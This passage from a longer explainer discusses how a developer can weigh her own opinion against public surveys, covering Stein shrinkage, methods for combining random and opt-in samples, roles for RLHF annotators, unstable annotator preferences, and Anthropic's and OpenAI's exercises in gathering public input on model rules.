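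A sensible compromise is to pull the observed variance of 167 toward her starting figure of 1,125. She could give the starting figure the weight of four questions' worth of data. The observed variance is based on three independent differences, so the weighted average is (4 × 1,125 + 3 × 167)/7, or about 714. After the allowance for an uncertain mean, her self-weight is 0.31 and her estimate is 56 instead of 63. How much weight to give the starting figure is a matter of judgement, but with only four questions it should be large.

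Even a reliable record adds little if a good survey of the new question exists. With a predictive variance of 208, her answer would get a weight of about 8% when combined with the survey that has a possible bias of 4 points, and 49% when combined with the one that could miss by 20 points. Calibration is therefore most useful for questions too new or too specific for anyone to have polled.

### Stein's result and the baseball players

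How far to trust an answer to one question can depend on the answers to other questions, which may seem odd. A related result surprised statisticians when Stein (1956) proved it in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*. Suppose you measure several unrelated quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed errors of the same known variance. The natural estimate of each quantity is its measurement. Stein showed that with three or more quantities, another method has a smaller expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. No such method exists for one or two quantities.

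The reason is that errors spread the measurements out. Take any point fixed in advance. On average, the measurements lie further from it than the true values do, so pulling them in somewhat brings them closer to the truth as a group. Willard James and Stein gave a simple rule for how far to pull in 1961. With k quantities and a fixed point c, the estimate for a measurement x is

c + (1 − (k − 2)/Q)(x − c),

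where Q is the sum of the squared distances of all the measurements from c, divided by the error variance. If the measurements are scattered no more widely than errors alone would scatter them, Q is close to k, and the rule moves them nearly all the way to c. If they are much more scattered, it hardly moves them. The expression in the first pair of brackets has the same role as the self-weight, except that it comes from the data instead of from assumed values of V, D and S.

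Many statisticians doubted that the gain was worth the trouble. At a meeting in 1972, John Tukey estimated the practical savings at 10% at most. Efron and Morris (1975) responded with a baseball example in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*. They took 18 major-league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict their batting averages (the share of attempts that produce a hit) for the rest of the season.

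The shrinkage rule gave each player's own early record a weight of 0.21 and the average of all 18 players a weight of 0.79. Predictions from the players' own records alone had a total squared error of 17.56 on the researchers' scale. Shrinkage reduced the error to 5.01 and gave more accurate predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, who had hit .400 in his first 45 attempts. The rule pulled his estimate down to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose, because baseball fans knew from earlier years that he was exceptional and therefore not exchangeable with the other 17 players.

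They also tried a compromise that limits how far an estimate may move from a player's own record. With the tighter of two limits, Clemente's estimate became .351. The total gain was a little smaller, and the limit did not help every unusual player. Thurman Munson started at .178 but hit .316 afterwards, so his estimate should have moved further than the limit allowed.

A textbook chapter, *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, confirms the pattern with 1,000 simulated seasons based on slightly different figures. Shrinkage was more accurate in total but less accurate for four players, the two best and the two worst. Clemente's shrunken estimate was below his true average in every simulated season. According to the chapter, anyone who learns from other cases has to choose which ones to use. The developer faces the same choice with her prior, since the public's average opinion of AI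 in general may be a poor centre for a question about medicine.

Efron and Morris's second example shows how shrinkage affects measurements that differ in precision, using rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 29% above what the ages of the city's residents would predict, but that figure had a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage cut it to under 4%. The next highest was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points, and shrinkage cut it only to 19%. The developer's own answer is less precise than a good survey, much as the first city's figure was less precise than the second's.

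Stein also connected his result to inverse-variance weighting. If the fixed point comes from an earlier experiment on the same quantities, and there are many of them, his method does about as well as averaging the two experiments with weights inversely proportional to their variances, even when the earlier experiment's variance is unknown.

Two conditions of Stein's theorem do not fit the developer well. Stein noted that somebody who cares about only one of the quantities gains nothing, because shrinking reduces the total error but makes some estimates worse. If she wants to know only about medical AI, her reasons for shrinking her answer are her prior and her record, not the theorem. The theorem also assumes that each measurement is right on average. Her answers share her group's deviation from the public, and pulling them toward a common centre will not remove it. Calibration questions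 can remove it, because they compare her answers with the public's instead of with one another.

### Combining random and non-random samples

Survey statisticians face the developer's problem on a larger scale. They often have a small random sample, which is expensive but nearly unbiased, and a large opt-in sample, which is cheap but biased by an unknown amount.

Elliott and Haviland (2007), in *Use of a web-based convenience sample to supplement a probability sample*, concluded that adding the convenience sample is worthwhile only if its bias after any adjustment is no more than about a tenth of the standard deviation of individual answers. For a yes-or-no question on which people are evenly divided, that is about 5 percentage points.

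The limit is so strict because even a small bias greatly reduces the value of a large sample. An opt-in sample of unlimited size with a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation is only as accurate as 100 randomly chosen people. Combined with a random sample of 1,000, it should get a weight of about 9%. On the developer's scale, this bias would be 3 points. The group deviation in the running example could easily be 15 points, or half a standard deviation, which is why an unlimited pool of developers was only as accurate as four random members of the public.

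Elliott and Haviland also found that the random sample should contain at least 1,000 to 10,000 people, because the statistician needs it to measure the bias of the non-random sample. A random sample of 400 people would have a sampling error of 1.5 points, which would make a bias of 3 points hard to measure.

Sakshaug, Wiśniowski and colleagues (2019), in *Supplementing small probability samples with nonprobability samples*, used a Bayesian approach that suits smaller samples. They formed a prior from the opt-in data, then updated it with the random sample. In simulations and a real application, this gave smaller squared errors than the random sample alone, and they estimated that it could cut costs by up to 55%. Wiśniowski, Sakshaug and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating probability and nonprobability samples for survey inference*, again found smaller errors when they added opt-in data to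 small random samples.

It is hard to decide how much to trust such a prior. *Pretest estimation in combining probability and non-probability samples* (2023) describes one option, which is to set the prior's variance to the squared gap between the results from the two samples. The method is for regression coefficients, but an average shows how it works. Suppose a random sample of 50 people has an average comfort of 45 and a large opt-in sample has an average of 52. The random sample's average has a variance of 900/50 = 18, and the prior has a variance of 7² = 49. The opt-in average then gets a weight of 27%, and the combined estimate is 46.9. If the opt-in average had been 47, its weight would have been 82%.

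This resembles calibrating with a single question and has the same weakness. The random sample's average could easily be off by 4 points, so a gap of only 2 may be due to chance. In that case the method would give far too much weight to the opt-in sample.

Other methods try to correct the opt-in sample before combining it with other data. In *Methods for Combining Probability and Nonprobability Samples Under Unknown Overlaps*, Savitsky, Williams and colleagues (2022) use a random sample to estimate how likely each person was to join the opt-in sample. Statisticians can then give more weight to the kinds of people who rarely join. Like poststratification, this works only if people with the same recorded characteristics answer alike whether or not they opted in.

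Sen and Lahiri also correct for insincere answers by comparing the two samples' responses to the same questions. Their combined estimate still does not always beat a large random sample alone. Pew Research Center noted in a presentation about mixed samples that the benefit may also vary between groups. All this work suggests that non-random data help most when random data are scarce, which agrees with the weights in the developer's case.

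### When the weights mislead

Inverse-variance weights depend on accurate variances, and calibration questions that differ from the new question can produce a variance that is much too small. Pew's experts and public gave almost identical answers on four of the topics in the earlier table: elections, control over AI, biased decisions and jobs for cashiers. Experts who had calibrated on these four alone would have given their own group's figures a weight of over 99%, and so estimated that about 73% of the public thought AI very likely to make people more productive, when the true figure was 17%.

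Those four questions are a deliberately bad choice, but someone could easily make a milder version of the same mistake by accident. People can calibrate only on questions that have already been surveyed, and a new question may be new because its subject is unfamiliar. The developer should choose questions that test the feature most likely to set her apart, here her confidence in the technology. She should also arrange the scales so that a higher number always means more favourable to AI. Otherwise her enthusiasm would push her answers above the population's on some questions and below it on others, and the mean difference would not measure it.

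A survey can also be accurate when it is done and wrong a month later because opinions have shifted. Even during an election campaign, statisticians find it hard to separate such shifts from errors in the polls themselves. *Bias and Excess Variance in Election Polling* (2022) reanalysed American polls with a model that allows voters to change their minds. Earlier estimates of the polls' bias turned out to be 10% too extreme for presidential elections and 25% too extreme for Senate elections.

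The slow drift assumed above would also be a poor description of opinion after a shock. If a medical chatbot caused a widely reported death, the public's comfort might fall by 15 points in a week, and the developer's survey and calibration record would both be out of date. Her current answer would reflect the news, so it should get more weight than before, but her reaction as a developer might be quite different from the public's.

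The weights also assume that the errors are independent. An opt-in panel may attract people who like technology, so its average and her own answer will tend to be wrong in the same direction. For a survey that could miss by 10 points, her self-weight would be 7% if the errors were independent, but almost exactly zero if they had a correlation of 0.3. Most of her error is personal to her, so a correlation that high would require the panel's bias to follow the developers' deviation closely. Still, if a survey of people like her agrees with her answer, that is weaker confirmation than it seems.

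Dependence is most extreme when the developer's prior already came from her own answer. People rarely form an expectation about the public without thinking about what they would say themselves. Suppose she starts at 50 and adjusts for her own answer to get 53.9. If she later remembers 53.9 as her general impression of the public and applies the formula again, she will get 56.8. Each repetition moves her closer to 65, her own answer minus the expected deviation, although she has learned nothing new.

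She can avoid counting her own opinion twice by basing her prior on something other than introspection, such as the public's answers to related questions, and writing it down before she considers her own view. If she cannot say where her expectation of 50 came from, she should suspect that her opinion already influenced it and give her own answer less additional weight than the formula allows.

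## When survey answers are not the right target

The developer in the running example has so far wanted to know how comfortable the public is with medical AI today. A good survey measures that almost directly, which is why her own answer got a weight of only 1.5%. But someone deciding how a medical chatbot should behave may want to know how comfortable people would be if they understood these systems better, or whether chatbots should give medical advice at all. Her answer of 80 and the survey's average of 45 are also evidence on these questions, but here the survey has less of an advantage.

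### Present opinion, informed opinion and what is right

Informed opinion is the average answer the public would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. A survey of present opinion differs from it by as much as the facts would change people's answers. The developer's answer already reflects those facts, so when she estimates informed opinion, she should correct only for the other ways in which developers are unusual.

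Suppose that 6 of the 15 points by which she expects developers to exceed the public come from knowledge, and 9 from enthusiasm and financial interest. She is unsure of both figures, and the variance D of 225 splits into 100 for knowledge and 125 for the rest. From her prior and the survey of 400 people, with its possible bias of 4 points, she estimates present opinion at 45.2, with a variance of about 17.5. Informed opinion should then be 6 points higher, at about 51.2, and the variance rises to 117.5 because she is unsure how far knowledge would move people.

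She now subtracts only 9 from her answer of 80, which leaves 71 with an error variance of 125 + 900 = 1,025. Her self-weight is

117.5 / (117.5 + 1,025) = 0.10,

and her estimate of informed opinion is 53.3. The survey still counts for much more than she does, but her own answer has about seven times the weight it had for present opinion.

This works only if she knows things the public does not and other people would react to them as she did. If the facts would not change the public's opinion, informed opinion is still about 45 and her estimate is 8 points too high.

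A survey can show which answer is correct only if people are at least slightly more likely to be right than they would be by chance. Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, describes the best case, in which people's errors are independent. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance is only 40%, that falls to about 2%. When everyone shares a misconception, their errors are not independent, and surveying more people will not correct for it.

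The developer's own judgement has to meet the same standard. It should count for more than one vote among 102 only if she has some reason to think she is more reliable than the others on this question, and disagreeing with the majority is not such a reason. A pharmacist asked about a drug dose has such a reason. It is much harder to say who is more reliable about whether a chatbot should tell a frightened patient a bleak prognosis. Some people would add that there is no correct answer, in which case the question is who should decide.

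### Three roles for annotators

The same uncertainty about the target arises when people rate AI outputs. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for these raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can supply evidence the designers lack, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, as a small sample of the public whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree. Each role calls for a different way of running the rating process.

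| What annotators do | Whom to choose | How to check their work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who answer as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own labels | As noise |
| Supply evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree | Usually as noise |
| Supply evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Not by agreement | As part of the result |
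| Exercise authority | A random, representative sample | Not by agreement | By a fair rule, such as majority vote |

OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labellers the first of these jobs, acknowledging that "we are aligning to our preferences". In 2022, researchers at Anthropic came closer to asking for evidence by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and not removing people for disagreeing.

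If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement, they should resemble the designers, even if that makes them unlike the public. One objection is that the designers may want the model to follow community standards, for instance about which words are offensive. Annotators who copy the designers' guesses about those standards will also copy their mistakes, so it matters again whether the annotators resemble the community. Another objection is that the designers may have no right to decide. Coyne accepts that this approach risks elitism and paternalism, but defends it for matters such as tone, where a company has some right to choose how its product sounds. The approach also makes clear who is responsible for the result.

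If annotators supply evidence about public opinion, designers can partly correct the error from an unrepresentative pool by subtracting a known group deviation or by reweighting. Coyne thinks accuracy is not all that matters, because leaving a group out of the pool can wrong its members, just as leaving them out of politics or art can. If annotators supply evidence about facts, the pool does not have to match the population, but it does need a wide range of experience. A thousand sighted annotators may never notice that a chatbot's description of a photograph is useless to a blind person, and if none of them does, reweighting cannot supply the missing judgement.

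If annotators have the authority to decide for others, it comes only from their being a random or representative sample, so an unrepresentative pool is unfair and no statistical correction can make it fair. Reweighting the InstructGPT labellers by age would have given one person nearly 40% of the weight. Even if that person had answered exactly as other older people would, those people would have had no part in the decision. Shrinkage is also inappropriate, just as it would be wrong for a returning officer who thinks the voters chose badly to average their choice with her own.

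One objection to giving annotators this authority is that they are usually asked whether an answer is harmful, which sounds like a request for evidence. Coyne replies that many cases are so open that settling them is closer to making a decision. A more serious objection is that the designers hire the annotators, write their instructions and choose how to combine their answers. Coyne compares the designers to governments, which create agencies that then act independently. But a law usually protects an independent agency, whereas a company can ignore its annotators or stop hiring them. The comparison holds only if the company commits in advance to accepting the result, and Coyne concedes that companies seldom do so explicitly.

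A company that selects annotators because they agree with its researchers therefore cannot also claim that the annotators represent the public. Coyne warns that such a claim makes responsibility for the model seem to shift to the annotators, even though the company has kept most of the control. He recommends different procedures for different questions: designers' judgement for tone, community opinion for offensiveness, knowledgeable annotators for drug doses, and a representative body for whether a chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. He leaves open who should decide when these conflict.

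### Answers without settled opinions

Whichever role annotators have, their ratings are useful only if they express more than a passing reaction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. It starts from a 1964 finding by the political scientist Philip Converse, who asked the same people the same political questions at different times. On several issues, their answers were so weakly related that many of these people probably had no opinion.

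Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (2026). In PluriHarms, Americans rated the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. One PRISM participant saw a chatbot return a simple greeting on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

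These are extreme cases. On three pairs of PluriHarms requests that one researcher judged to mean the same thing, 71% of the annotators' paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart.

The researchers then scored each annotator's inconsistency by dividing how widely the person's ratings varied across requests on one theme, such as privacy, by how widely they varied across requests picked at random. The more consistent half rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in 18.6% of cases, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful.

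That percentage may be too high. In the simulation behind it, five annotators judged each of the 150 requests in PluriHarms, with 50 as the dividing line. The majority verdict differed from the full pool's for 17 requests when the five came from the consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. Removing the inconsistent annotators therefore changed about 11% of verdicts. The published figure seems to include both counts, which add up to 18.7% of requests. Removing half of the annotators at random would also have changed some verdicts, because opinion on many requests was close to evenly divided.

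The score does not show that anyone changed their mind, either. Someone can sensibly rate a question about choosing a password at 5 and a request for help with stalking at 95, which makes their ratings on privacy vary widely. Some annotators counted as inconsistent may have been drawing finer distinctions than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether removing such annotators would produce a better reward model.

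The 13-point difference still matters to anyone who treats a survey average as the truth. If unsettled answers were only noise around the same average as everyone else's, the noise would average out in a larger sample. Here the two halves had different averages, so the result depends on whose answers count. An estimate of present opinion should include people with no settled view, because they are part of the public too. There is a better case for giving unstable answers less weight when estimating informed opinion or what is right.

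The effect on the developer's self-weight is small. Dropping the less consistent half would move an average like this by half of 13 points, or about 6.6. If she treats that as another possible bias in her survey, the survey's error variance rises from about 18 to 62, and the weight on her own answer rises from 1.5% to about 5%.

Her own answer may be unstable too. Suppose half of her individual variance of 900 comes from her mood, the question's wording and whatever she has just read. If she answered differently worded versions of the question on four different days and averaged her answers, that half would shrink from 450 to about 112. If she had no survey, this averaging would raise her self-weight from 0.26 to 0.34.

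People can also give stable answers but mean different things by them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale read what PRISM participants wanted from AI and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, far more than asked for anything else. Some of them meant that a model should cite sources, others that it should rely on experts, and a few that it should offer unpopular views. A developer who saw only the 49% would not know about these different meanings, and a chatbot that repeated the expert consensus would satisfy only some of the people who asked for truthfulness.

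### Separating knowledge from selection and interest

A developer who dislikes a survey result can always say that the public would agree with her if it knew what she knows, and sometimes she will be right. For example, a developer who has tested medical chatbots knows how often they invent drug interactions, and most survey respondents don't. Their answers may be a poor guide even to what they would want for themselves if they knew this.

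But developers also differ from the public because they chose the field and have a financial interest in it, so the 39-point gap between Pew's experts and the public on whether AI will be good for the United States cannot show how knowledge affects opinion. To measure that effect, researchers have to teach people who did not choose the field and do not profit from it.

Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, do this on a large scale. The organisers survey a random sample of the public and invite them to spend a few days together. The participants read briefing papers that set out the arguments on each side, discuss them in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with one another. Then they answer the same survey again. A control group answers both surveys without attending, which shows how much opinion would have changed anyway.

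In September 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought more than 500 registered American voters to Texas for a long weekend called America in One Room. The share of Republican participants who thought that undocumented immigrants should have to return to their home countries before applying to come legally fell from 79% before the event to 40% after it. Selection cannot explain the change, because the same people answered both times. Nor can financial self-interest, because they gained no new financial stake in immigration over the weekend.

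Something other than the facts may have changed the participants' minds. They had also spent days talking politely to strangers with other views, and some may have adjusted their answers to fit in. The organisers chose the briefing papers, so their opinions could have affected the result.

An information experiment tests the effect of a fact more directly. The researcher tells the fact to a randomly chosen group of respondents, then asks everyone the same question. In 2001 the political scientist Martin Gilens reported that Americans who had just learned that the crime rate was falling were less likely to want more spending on prisons. Random selection should have made the two groups alike in every other way. But each experiment covers only one or two facts, which the researcher has to choose.

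Either method could show how much of the 39-point gap between AI experts and the public comes from knowledge. Suppose the share of the public expecting AI to be good for the country rose from Pew's 17% to a hypothetical 27% after a balanced briefing, while a control group's share did not change. Knowledge would then account for 10 points, and selection, interest and anything the briefing left out would account for the other 29. An expert estimating informed opinion should leave the 10 points in and correct for most of the 29, but an expert estimating present opinion should correct for all 39.

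### How developers have consulted the public

Two AI companies have compared their own written rules with the views of a public sample. Anthropic did so in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Anthropic was already training its models on a written list of principles, which it called a constitution. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals.

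The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a second constitution and left out those that divided the participants. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic trained an experimental model on it, and in 2024 said it had added a principle about disability rights from this research to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In Coyne's terms, the participants had some authority over the experimental model, but they only supplied evidence for Anthropic's products, and the company decided how to use it.

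OpenAI's rules are in a document called the Model Spec. When OpenAI revised them in February 2025, it said it had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people and wanted much broader public input in future. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise that followed in August. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices.

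OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read, and compared its rankings with theirs. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% reflects more than agreement with the rules. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted them, so the model may have ranked some responses as people did because of that training rather than anything in the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the requests, and all the participants could read English.

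OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes, then reviewed them internally. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, lists one of the changes OpenAI adopted. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content", and the new wording specifies that this means content for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them.

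According to the same summary, OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the models to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share wanted the models to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this matched its own intentions, but it needed to do more work on safeguards first.

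OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) also includes the criteria by which participants judged the responses, many of which conflicted. On a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the model to explain the Islamic context. For each request, the researchers also listed up to four popular and compatible criteria, and they say this list often reflects the dominant views among the participants.

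Hitzig and colleagues then tested the criteria on new responses to 140 of the requests, with 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones. When two responses scored differently, participants preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched participants' average ranking of the responses in about 75% of comparisons. The researchers add that a higher score is not always better, because what the participants wanted may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

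That is a reasonable position for a company that wants to know what is right, or what people would want if they were better informed. It also leaves the company free to set aside any answer it dislikes. OpenAI says its reviewers considered dangers the participants could not see in single examples, such as mass manipulation, and product changes already under way. The reviewers knew about dangers that the participants didn't, but the product changes are closer to a company interest.

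OpenAI could have tested whether learning about the risk of mass targeting changed participants' views on tailored political content, by explaining the risk to a random half of them before asking what the rule should be. If most of that half had opposed tailored content, the refusal would have matched their informed opinion. If most had still wanted it, OpenAI would have needed some other justification for overruling them.
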